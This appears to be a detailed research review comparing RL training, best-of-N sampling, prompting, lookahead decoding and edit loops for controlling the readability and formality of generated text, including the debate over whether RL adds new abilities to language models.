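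The rise from 0.147 to 0.160 is too small to conclude that RL made side effects worse. With 1,024 requests and standard deviations of about 0.3, each mean has a standard error of about 0.01, even if the requests are all independent. Chang and colleagues say their reported results are statistically significant in a paired test, which compares two models on the same requests and can detect smaller shifts. Even so, a difference of 0.013 has little practical importance.

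The standard deviations suggest that the pattern of side effects changed with training. The starting model's scores had a mean of 0.147. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.354, which they reach only if every score is either 0 or 1. The starting model's standard deviation was 0.328, so its side effects were close to all or nothing. Most of its rewrites moved straight along the requested line or not at all, and a minority moved almost entirely sideways. The trained model's standard deviation was 0.292, further below its limit of 0.367, so more of its rewrites must have had partial side effects.

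Orthogonality is a share of the total movement, so the same score means a larger unrequested change when a model makes larger edits. At an orthogonality of 0.16, a rewrite that gets 0.3 grades harder shifts formality by about 0.14 points, while one that gets three grades harder shifts it by 1.4 points, which a reader would be more likely to notice.

### How copying flattered the starting model

The starting model returned the source text unchanged on 135 of the 1,024 requests (13.2%), and the trained model never did. A copy counts as having no side effects, so these 135 answers lowered the starting model's average orthogonality even though they were useless to the person who asked for a change.

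If the copies all scored 0, the other 889 answers averaged 0.147 × 1,024/889, or about 0.169, slightly higher than the trained model's 0.160. On this comparison, RL removed the copying and left the side effects of actual rewrites about the same, or perhaps a little smaller. This comparison is rough because the requests that produced copies may have been unusually hard or easy, and the trained model had to rewrite those texts too.

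When the starting model did make changes, they were usually small. Chang and colleagues compared each rewrite with its source using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. Identical texts score 1. The average score was 0.864 for the starting model, 0.761 for best-of-128 and 0.529 for the trained model. Leaving out the exact copies lowers the starting model's average only to about 0.84, so most of its other rewrites must also have stayed close to the original wording.

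This makes the trained model's orthogonality look better than it does in the table. The model changed far more of the text and came much closer to the requested amount, but no larger a share of its movement was in directions that weren't requested.

Using full steering error as the reward discourages copying, because a copy misses the target by the full size of the requested change. Other rewards need a separate safeguard against copying. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences to make them harder to translate, with separate rewards for keeping the meaning, the approximate length and correct grammar. A reward for keeping the meaning is highest when nothing changes, so the paper uses a version that doesn't push the model towards near-copies.

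### Rewarding only one kind of error

Chang and colleagues also trained two models to test what happens when the reward leaves out one kind of error. One was rewarded only for low miscalibration and the other only for low orthogonality. They argue for using full steering error on the assumption that the properties are independent and every target is reachable, in which case reducing one kind of error need not increase the other.

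Rewarding only low orthogonality nearly eliminated side effects (mean 0.025), but miscalibration rose to 1.463 and steering error to 0.386. Both scores are worse than the starting model's and probably worse than those from returning every text unchanged.

The model can't have reached these scores by copying alone, because a copy has a miscalibration of 1. A score above 1 means a rewrite went more than twice as far as requested or moved in the wrong direction. Orthogonality penalizes neither mistake if the movement stays on the requested line. The averages don't show which mistake was more common.

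With a reward for miscalibration only, orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.366, as one would expect if larger edits naturally change the other property too. With the full reward, miscalibration improved even more, but orthogonality was only 0.160, so including side effects in the reward seems to have limited them.

More surprisingly, the model whose reward was based only on miscalibration ended up more miscalibrated than the one trained on the full error (0.542 compared with 0.294). Chang and colleagues suspect that the partial reward leaves too much unspecified. When the request is about reading difficulty, for example, every level of formality gets the same reward, so the model may learn behavior that works on the training texts but not on new ones.

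Another possible reason is how miscalibration is scaled. It divides the error by the size of the request, so a miss of 0.1 counts seven times as much on a request for a change of 0.1 as on one for 0.7. Small requests may therefore dominate the training, and settings that work well for steering error may not suit a reward on a different scale. The standard deviations in the table describe variation between requests, not between runs, so each training run would need to be repeated several times to show how much of the difference is due to chance. MLD3 includes scripts for RL fine-tuning in its public code, but lists the feature as undocumented and warns that such scripts are not well tested.

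Similar trade-offs appear when a reward measures readability but not accuracy. In *RephQA* (2025), a test of answers to public health questions, RL made the answers easier to read but often less accurate.

### Requests that change both properties

Each training request changed just one property. Chang and colleagues then gave the model requests to change both reading difficulty and formality, some correlated ("harder to read and more formal") and some anti-correlated ("harder to read and less formal"). They report that the gap in orthogonality between the two types of request almost disappeared, and interpret this as better independent control of each property.

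| Request type | Starting model | Best-of-128 | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap closed mainly because the trained model did worse on correlated requests, the easier type. Orthogonality on these requests rose by 0.106, which accounts for nearly 90% of the change in the gap, while orthogonality on anti-correlated requests fell by 0.013. The simple average orthogonality across the two types rose from 0.273 to 0.320.

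High orthogonality here means that the model changed the two properties in the wrong proportion or moved one of them in the wrong direction. These scores don't measure side effects in the usual sense, because both properties were requested.

Training may have made the model's changes to difficulty and formality more independent of each other. The starting model tends to move the two together, which helps with correlated requests and hurts with anti-correlated ones. If training broke that link, the model would lose both the advantage and the handicap. It would then have to get the proportions right by deliberately controlling both properties, a skill its training requests never required.

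Suppose a user wants equal changes in both properties, and the model makes one change in full but only half of the other. Orthogonality is then 0.32, whether the two changes go in the same direction or in opposite ones. The trained model scored almost exactly this on both types. The example shows how a model could treat the properties independently and still combine them poorly, though it doesn't prove that this is what happened.

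Orthogonality also doesn't measure how far the model moved in the requested direction. Total steering error on these requests may have fallen even though the proportions got worse, much as it did in the one-property test. It is plausible that RL disentangles the two properties, but the smaller gap is weak evidence that users who want both changes get better rewrites.

By comparison, best-of-128 sampling, which selects the draft with the lowest total error, left the gap almost intact. Its orthogonality was slightly higher than the starting model's on both types of request. Choosing among the starting model's drafts did not remove the link between difficulty and formality.

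### Two sample rewrites

Chang and colleagues print two extreme examples of how the trained model edits. They chose one rewrite because it differed most from a source that the starting model had copied, and the other because it had the largest reduction in sideways error.

The first is the news story about Natalia Kills, which the trained model turned into slangy gossip with a higher reading grade. The model lowered the formality score by 17.3 points, largely by adding adverbs and interjections such as "totally" and "like". Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%.

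Those two increases could account for the entire drop. Together they add 17.2 percentage points to the word classes that lower the formality score. If the nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles that raise the score lost the same share, it would fall by 17.2 points. The formula depends only on word classes, so a slang verb like "roasted" lowers the score no more than any other verb. Filler words lower the score efficiently but make sentences longer.

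In the second example, the user wanted the Reddit post to be easier to read as well as more formal, but the starting model opened it with "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". The trained model's version begins "The events of last night occurred after midnight."

| Version | Reading grade | Formality score | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6.0 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 1.1 |
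| Starting model | 13.2 | 64.0 | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Trained model | 5.8 | 53.7 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Both models used longer words than the source. In the trained model's version, the extra 0.3 syllables per word add about 3.5 grade levels, but the average sentence is ten words shorter, which subtracts 3.9 and leaves the text about as easy to read as the source. Raising formality usually requires a compensating edit like this, and the starting model didn't make one.

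The trained model still fell well short of the request. The prompt used neither "slightly" nor "much", which in this study means a change of 0.2 to 0.5, so the reading grade should have dropped by at least two, but it dropped by only 0.2. Formality rose by 0.435 on the probe's scale, towards the top of the requested range. For any target in those ranges, orthogonality was at least 0.89 for the starting model's version and between 0.33 and 0.82 for the trained model's. That is a large improvement, but the score is poor for an example that shows RL at its best.

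The steering error printed for the starting model's version, 0.623, also seems wrong. The user wanted reading difficulty to fall from 0.317 on the probe's scale, but it rose to 1.000, so the error on that property alone was more than 0.683.

In the Reddit post, the trained model shortened sentences, which offset the longer words and kept the text from getting harder. In the news story, it lengthened sentences with filler, which made the text harder without being asked to. The model can evidently make the compensating edit, but it doesn't do so reliably.

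### Was the starting model unfairly timid?

The prompts for both sample rewrites include the instruction to change nothing else. The starting model probably received this instruction throughout the test, so its scores may understate what it could do with a better prompt. In the four-property test, removing the instruction and adding a list of suggested edits reduced median miscalibration by a third.

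RL may therefore have worked partly by teaching the model to give less weight to an instruction the user could simply have deleted. That would lower miscalibration, end the copying and make the edits bolder, which are the three clearest effects of the training. The same concern applies to best-of-128, because its drafts would come from the same cautious model.

This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If a better prompt also cut miscalibration by a third on the two-property probe, the starting model's score would fall from 0.986 to about 0.66, still more than twice the trained model's 0.294. But the two tests differ in several ways, and the prompt could have a larger effect when there is only one change to make. Running the starting model on the same 1,024 requests without the negative instruction would settle the question and needs no further training.

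## Does training add an ability or make rare answers common?

After RL, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B came closer to the requested text than the best of 128 answers from the starting model. Training may have given the model a new ability, or the starting model may already have been able to produce such rewrites but rarely did, and training made them common. In the second case, a user with enough drafts and an exact score could in principle get the same results without training.

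### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

Vafa and colleagues divide a user's disappointment with a model into two parts. Suppose every output has a score for how well it meets one user's goal. Then

producibility gap = best possible score − best score among the model's outputs

steerability gap = best score among the model's outputs − score of the output the user gets

The two gaps add up to the user's total shortfall. If a perfect image would score 10 but the model's best image would score 9 and the user ends up with a 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4.

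The best output a model could produce for a given goal is usually unknown, so Vafa and colleagues used a model's own output as the goal. They showed a user an image the model had generated and asked the user to recreate it by prompting the same model. Because the model had already produced the image, the producibility gap was zero and any shortfall was a failure of steering.

The test covered ten image models and 554 goal images, and users had five attempts at each goal image. Other people rated the results as unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Poor descriptions can't explain all of these failures, because raters thought 54% of first prompts described the goal image better than they described the image the model produced.

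Users' best attempts were somewhat better than their first. To find out how much of that improvement came from learning, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations of a user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the images. A program then picked the variation whose image was closest to the goal. With as many attempts as the users had, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. This method is much like best-of-N sampling, except that it samples prompts instead of drafts. The results suggest that people who keep rewording a prompt gain a good deal from having more tries.

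A different way of steering worked better. After the first prompt, a program offered two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current image. RL learned how large the variations should be, depending on the number of the attempt and on whether the user had just accepted a suggestion. In a study with 500 people, the average gain in similarity to the goal image from the first image to the last was:

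| Steering method | General images | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing suggestions, without RL | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing suggestions, with RL | 0.053 | 0.072 |

The full method more than doubled the improvement from rewording, but more than half of the extra gain came from the suggestions alone. RL tuned only the suggestions and left the image model's weights unchanged, so the model did not learn to draw anything new. Users got better images because they had a better way to search for them.

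Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller study of five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and users had five attempts to get the same rewrite from the same model. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first about half the time, no better than chance. This probably overstates the difficulty of ordinary use, because the study banned users from including any word from the goal headline in their prompts, to stop them from dictating the answer.

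The rewriting study's steering error mixes the two gaps, because Chang and colleagues didn't check whether the model could produce each requested text. Best-of-128 sampling partly separates them. On the two-property probe, it cut the mean error from 0.300 to 0.210 with the same weights and prompts, so at least 0.09 of the starting model's error was a steerability gap. The remaining 0.210 could come from either gap.

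A model with less varied outputs can be easier to steer. When Vafa and colleagues limited an image model to a single random seed, users came closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching images from other models. RL might involve a similar trade-off, since it often makes a model's answers less varied.

### How far each method can raise a rare answer

For a language model, the line between lacking an ability and rarely showing it depends on how many attempts one allows. The model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, however small, so strictly speaking it can already produce any text, and RL can't add to what it can produce. The practical question is how rare a good answer can be before a method fails to find it.

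Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely. RL has no fixed limit of this kind. The exact solution to RL with a KL penalty scales each answer's old probability in proportion to e^(reward/β), so an answer with a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0, whatever its reward. A very rare answer can become common if its reward is high enough compared with β. The following table assumes that every answer is either good or bad, and that good answers earn 5β or 10β more reward:

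| Good answers at the start | Best-of-128 | RL, reward gap of 5β | RL, reward gap of 10β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reward gap of 5β, RL multiplies the odds of a good answer by e⁵, or about 148, which is about as much as best-of-128 does. With a gap of 10β, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

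Real training falls short of the exact solution because the model learns only from the answers it samples. The training run in the rewriting study included about 197,000 rewrites. A kind of rewrite that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 20 times in that run, and one that occurs once in a million would probably never appear.

A graded score partly makes up for a lack of good samples. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, they all get the same reward, and an algorithm that compares answers within a group learns nothing from them. Steering error is a graded score, so it can rank rewrites even when all of them are poor.

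Suppose a user wants formality to fall by 0.4, and a model's rewrites lower it by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about one rewrite in 740 lowers it enough. If training favours the rewrites that lower formality most and the average drop grows to 0.2, about 2% are enough, and at an average of 0.3 about 16% are. Training can thus gradually reach answers that the model would almost never have sampled at the start.

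### What it means to beat 128 drafts

Beating best-of-128 doesn't show that the trained rewriter gained a new ability, because 128 drafts are a small sample. If the starting model produces a good enough rewrite once in 1,000 drafts, only 12% of sets of 128 drafts will contain one.

The min-p cutoff narrowed the range further by removing unlikely tokens, so any rewrite containing one had a probability of exactly 0. Chang and colleagues used the same cutoff when they sampled rewrites for training. Training on other texts could still have raised such a token above the cutoff, because all requests share the same weights. The trained model could then write something that the starting model could have written only with the cutoff switched off, no matter how many drafts were sampled.

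A more informative test would draw, say, 1,000 rewrites per request from both models and count the requests for which at least one rewrite comes close to the target. If the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of rewrites grew, training would mainly have made good rewrites more common. The rewriting study does not include this comparison, but other researchers have made it for mathematics and code.

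### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on problems whose answers a program can check. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k needs no selector, so a high score doesn't show that a user could pick out the correct answer.

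The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, was 1. When *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models solved more on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its average on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50%.

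Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning by hand. On 24 of the 25 school mathematics questions that a starting model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, it produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the starting model, and found that these answers resembled ones the starting model was already likely to give. This evidence is thin because it covers only two competition problems.

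Yue and colleagues concluded that RL as practised at the time made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did seem to add new solutions, since a distilled model stayed well ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts.

In one of the strongest replies, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls at high *k* but dispute what the fall means. They point out that a problem solved once in eight training attempts is already almost certain to be solved at least once in 256. Further training on it can barely raise pass@256, but it does make the answers less varied. They also tracked problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other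 problems stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gains.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. With no correct answers to reinforce, training could only make the sampled answers less likely. This still helped because the probability they lost went to other answers.

Their results don't prove that the newly solved problems were impossible before. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their own method, which mostly trains on unsolved problems, raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, but only from 80.9% to 81.1% on a larger benchmark.

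Controlled experiments can settle more, because the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on before RL. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to replace strings of symbols with shorter ones, one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They then trained it with RL on puzzles that required reducing a long string to a single symbol, and made some too long to solve step by step within the space allowed.

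The starting model solved none of the hardest puzzles in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it reliably solved such puzzles within 16. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". A comparison model trained only to imitate its own successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. RL did better partly because the model also learned from its failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3 4B, an existing language model, on problems about simplifying logic circuits.

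The earlier training contained none of the shortcuts, but RL built them from rules the model already knew. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do before RL. She taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Doing both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models learned the operations separately, and some also saw a few hundred examples that combined them. She then applied the same RL to all the models.

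| Model and earlier training | Solved in 1 attempt, before → after RL | Solved in 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, operations taught separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, operations taught separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

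Qwen could perform both operations perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because it never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. Gemma did equally badly on the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to begin improving it. A hundred examples combining the two operations had a similar effect on Qwen. Where solutions were already common, as in the last row, RL mainly made the model more reliable on a single attempt, the pattern Yue and colleagues reported.

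Other work suggests that RL often changes a model very little. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze a starting model and trained only one added vector in each of a chosen set of layers to make it imitate its RL-trained version. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, yet they recovered over 85% of RL's gains on most tasks. For Qwen3 8B, a vector in every layer comes to about 150,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion weights. Such a small change has little room for a whole new procedure, so most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Vectors worked much less well for imitating teachers that hadn't been trained with RL, which fits the contrast Yue and colleagues drew between RL and distillation. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that a linear approximation around the starting model often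 describes the trained model well.

It is still unclear whether longer training adds abilities. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on RL in practice, the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run. The team had not tried the recipes for prolonged training whose developers claim better results. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, prolonged training has extended what models can solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but has levelled off on others. All of these experiments used open models of modest size, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading models of late 2026.

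In the rewriting study, RL probably did more to make rare answers common than to add an ability. Some of the starting model's drafts were already better than its usual answer, and an 8-billion-parameter model can easily use shorter sentences or more slang. Requests to change two properties in opposite directions look more like Qu's combined operations. Training on one change at a time barely improved the direction of the model's edits on those requests, as we would expect if combining changes is a skill that needs its own examples.

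### When training pays for itself

If RL mostly makes good rewrites cheaper to find, its value depends on how many rewrites people need. Chang and colleagues report that a main training run took about six GPU-days, or 144 GPU-hours. Best-of-128 took up to 7.5 GPU-hours more than writing one answer per request. Assuming these times refer to the 2,048 requests of the main probe, the extra sampling costs about 13 GPU-seconds per request. Training costs the same as this extra sampling after

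2,048 × 144 / 7.5 ≈ 39,000 requests

A person with a few letters to rewrite will never get there, but a popular writing tool could pass this number in a day.

The figure assumes that training succeeds on the first attempt. Chang and colleagues estimate that their experiments, including preliminary ones, took about 75 GPU-days in total, nearly all for training. A team that had to repeat all that work would need about 490,000 requests to break even.

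A more efficient training program could lower the threshold. At the speed of the best-of-128 experiment, generating 197,000 rewrites would take about 6 of the 144 GPU-hours. Most of the GPU time therefore seems to go to updating the weights and other overhead.

The comparison also depends on the number of drafts. Best-of-4 should use at most 1.5 extra GPU-hours per 2,048 requests, so the break-even point should be at least 197,000 requests. It would also leave larger errors than best-of-128.

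Training is also less flexible than best-of-N when goals change. The trained rewriter learned to control difficulty and formality, so a team that also wanted to control length would probably have to train it again. With best-of-N, the team would only have to add word count to the score.

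## Do other tasks rank the methods the same way?

In the rewriting study, RL came closest to the requested amount, best-of-128 had slightly fewer side effects, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Results on other tasks only partly match these. Training usually beats prompting when the model is small, but prompting a large model with a well-described target can work about as well. Methods that use a score while the model is still writing or editing sometimes do better than both training and prompting.

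Almost all of these experiments test reading level, because it is easy to score. The researchers also define side effects more loosely than Chang and colleagues do, because a summary or a new story has no source text whose other properties should all stay the same. They look for lost information, changed meaning or clumsy prose.

### Summaries at a requested reading level

An early comparison comes from Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*. They had models summarize news articles at four levels of Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same ingredients as the Flesch–Kincaid grade but gives easier texts a higher score:

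reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The targets were 90 (suitable for an 11-year-old), 70 (middle school), 50 (high school) and 30 (college). The articles themselves all scored below 50.

Ribeiro and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for three-sentence summaries suited to a sixth-grade student, a college student and so on. They also drew three summaries per request and kept the one closest to the target readability. They trained Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model, on articles paired with existing summaries. Each training prompt included the exact reading ease of its summary, so the model could learn what "readability level 62" looks like.

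They then continued training this model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The reward was

reward = e^(−miss² / 200)

A perfect summary scores 1, one that is off by 10 points scores 0.61, and one that is off by 30 scores 0.01. Very poor summaries all score about the same, so it is hard for RL to learn from them. Starting from a model that was already fairly close to the targets reduced this problem.

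| Method | Average miss | Average reading ease when asked for 90 | When asked for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 24.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5, best of three | 18.4 | 50.9 | 33.4 |
| Flan-T5, supervised training | 15.1 | 67.6 | 41.1 |
| Flan-T5, supervised training and RL | 11.8 | 77.8 | 43.8 |
| Flan-T5, supervised training and lookahead | 4.5 | 83.2 | 31.9 |

The requests had little effect on GPT-3.5, whose average reading ease changed by 7 points when the target changed by 60. But the gap between GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 can't be attributed to training alone, because they are different models and only Flan-T5 received the target as a number.

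Comparisons within each model are fairer. Three drafts reduced GPT-3.5's average miss by 24%, and RL reduced Flan-T5's by 22%. RL therefore had no clear advantage over three drafts here, unlike in the rewriting study.

Some of RL's improvement also came from making summaries easier to read at every requested level. Most of the gain was at the easiest level, where the average miss fell from 22.5 to 13.3. Summaries for college students were already too easy, and RL made them slightly easier, so their average miss rose from 14.7 to 15.6.

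### How lookahead decoding works

Lookahead decoding was by far the most accurate method in this experiment. Before choosing each token, a program has the model write a short continuation after each candidate, then measures how close the resulting text is to the target. In outline, it picks the token with the highest

log-probability + *w* × closeness of the best continuation to the target

where *w* sets how much the target matters. Suppose the text so far is "My bus didn't come, so I walked home and got", and the model rates "saturated" slightly more likely than "soaked". If the reader is 11, the continuation after "soaked" will probably score closer to 90, so the program may choose "soaked" anyway.

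This is similar to best-of-N sampling, but the selection happens at every token, so the program can correct the text as it goes instead of discarding a draft that starts well and ends badly. Looking further ahead also helped, reducing the average miss on a validation set from 6.1 points with continuations of 3 tokens to 4.5 with continuations of 20.

The main disadvantage of lookahead is the extra compute, since the model writes many continuations that the program throws away. It also needs access to the token probabilities and a score that works on unfinished text.

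### What the easier summaries lost

The side effects were largest at the easiest level. After RL, overlap with the reference summaries, measured by shared word sequences, fell from 35.4 to 28.6. Overlap is a weak measure of lost content, because a summary in simpler words will match the reference less even if it includes every fact.

The human ratings are better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers sets of three summaries and asked them to pick the most and least informative. They converted these choices into ratings that started at 25, using a method similar to how chess players are rated from wins and losses. At the easiest level, informativeness was rated 21.2 after supervised training and 7.9 after RL.

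A summary for an 11-year-old has less room for detail, so some loss of informativeness is probably unavoidable. But lookahead produced even easier summaries than RL and had an informativeness rating of 16.3, so much of RL's loss was avoidable.

Lookahead had different side effects. At the easiest level, it scored 0.54 for factual consistency, compared with 0.58 for RL and 0.63 for supervised training alone. It scored 0.80 for coherence, compared with 0.92 for the other two.

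Workers also rated how readable the summaries were in a separate set of comparisons, and the methods with easier formula scores did not get clearly higher ratings. At the easiest level, supervised training scored 33.4, RL 34.7 and lookahead 30.4, each with an uncertainty of more than 2 points. RL had raised the formula's score by ten points without clearly improving the rating. Lookahead came closest to the formula's target of 90 but had the lowest rating.

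### Stories for language learners

Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, asked models to write short stories for people learning English. Each request included a plot summary and one of the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which run from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. A regression model scored each story's level from its linguistic features, with A1 as 1 and C2 as 6, and

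control error = (scored level − requested level)²

A miss of half a level counts as 0.25, one level as 1 and two levels as 4. The requested levels were random, so a model that always wrote halfway between B1 and B2 would have an average control error of about 2.9.

Malik and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying the tokens a method needs by the model's parameter count. They assumed GPT-4 has at least 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, because OpenAI hasn't published the actual figure. The table below shows compute relative to one request to the fine-tuned small model, excluding training.

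| Model and method | Control error | Relative cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, level named in the prompt | 2.76 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 1.53 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 0.81 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned, then PPO | 0.39 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned, then PPO, best of three | 0.15 | 3 |
| GPT-4, level named in the prompt | 0.57 | at least 30 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.28 | at least 210 |

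For Llama 2, the methods rank in much the same order as in the rewriting study. Just naming the target level in the prompt was hardly better than always writing at a middle level, a good prompt helped, and training helped much more. Choosing the best of three drafts from the trained model further cut its control error by more than half.

GPT-4 did well with prompting alone, which suggests that prompts may have worked poorly in the rewriting study partly because it tested a small model. The task was also easier to describe in a prompt, because CEFR levels have official descriptions that GPT-4 already knew, while no such descriptions exist for "slightly more formal" on Chang and colleagues' scale.

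The best prompt described all six levels and included an example text at the requested one. Adding examples for the other five levels more than doubled the prompt's length and didn't improve control. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) also reports that more detail was not always better. For Arabic essays, prompts that added vocabulary tended to do worse than prompts that focused on structure.

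The small model's success also depended on the large one, because GPT-4 wrote the 2,000 stories that Malik and colleagues used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 could already vary the difficulty of its stories, but its levels didn't match the scorer's. PPO, with the negative of control error as the reward, mostly corrected this mismatch. Correcting a similar mismatch is probably also part of what RL did for the rewriting model.

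RL worked better on some models than others. Mistral 7B's control error fell only from 0.69 to 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05 on each figure. Training was also unstable, and models trained for too long produced repetitive text or meaningless bytes.

The measured side effects were small. Thirteen volunteers rated the language of the RL-trained Llama's stories 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4's, and both models' stories matched their plots about equally well. The volunteers also compared pairs of stories for difficulty, and Malik and colleagues concluded that people can't perceive improvements in control error below about 0.25. The best trained set-up's lead over GPT-4 with its best prompt may therefore hardly matter to a learner.

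### Measuring and editing in a loop

A program can also measure a text, ask the model to edit it, and repeat until it meets the target. In Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, the loop works like this:

1. Compute the passage's grade level as the average of four readability formulas.
2. Stop if the grade is inside the target band.
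3. Otherwise, ask the model to replace words, restructure sentences, or do both.
4. Check that the edited passage still contains enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords.
5. Keep the edit if it passes the check and is in the band or closer to its centre. If not, discard it and try another kind of edit.

The loop runs for at most five rounds. The model only writes and edits, and ordinary code makes every decision. Like best-of-N, this method needs a score for each request, but each attempt builds on the best version so far instead of starting from scratch.

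The experiment had five target bands, from grades 6–8 to grades 14–20. With a single prompt, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash hit the band in 21% to 32% of cases. With the loop, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 hit it in 93% to 99% of cases, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

In the first condition, the model wrote a new passage about a topic such as marine ecosystems. In the second, it edited a passage from an archive of earlier outputs, and that passage may already have been close to the target. Because the starting points differed, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the loop.

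Hit rates were still much higher with the loop, rising from 32% to 93% for GPT-5 mini and from 21% to 99% for Grok. At the single-prompt rates, six independent drafts would include a hit at most about 90% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 76% for Grok. The loop did better with fewer attempts, which suggests that correcting a draft can be more efficient than starting again.

With a single prompt, the passages were 1.7 to 3.2 grades too easy at the two easiest levels, 5.5 to 6.7 grades too hard at the middle level, and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard at the top two levels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the remedy is feedback rather than a better prompt. But because the errors follow a pattern, a prompt should be able to partly correct them, for example by asking for a lower level whenever the model is known to overshoot.

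That correction would have to be worked out separately for each model and prompt. In *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the errors went the other way. Four models asked for health answers at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15 wrote text that was too easy, especially at the higher grades. In *MedReadCtrl* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 also strayed further from the requested grade as it rose, while a version of Llama 3 trained for the task stayed close.

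To measure lost content, Zhou and colleagues calculate the share of the source's names, numbers and keywords that survive:

fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

Accepted passages scored 0.92 to 0.93 on average. The minimum score for most edits was only 0.72, so a passage that kept all the names and numbers could pass with every keyword missing. The check also can't detect invented facts or changed meaning. According to the paper, changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would not change the score.

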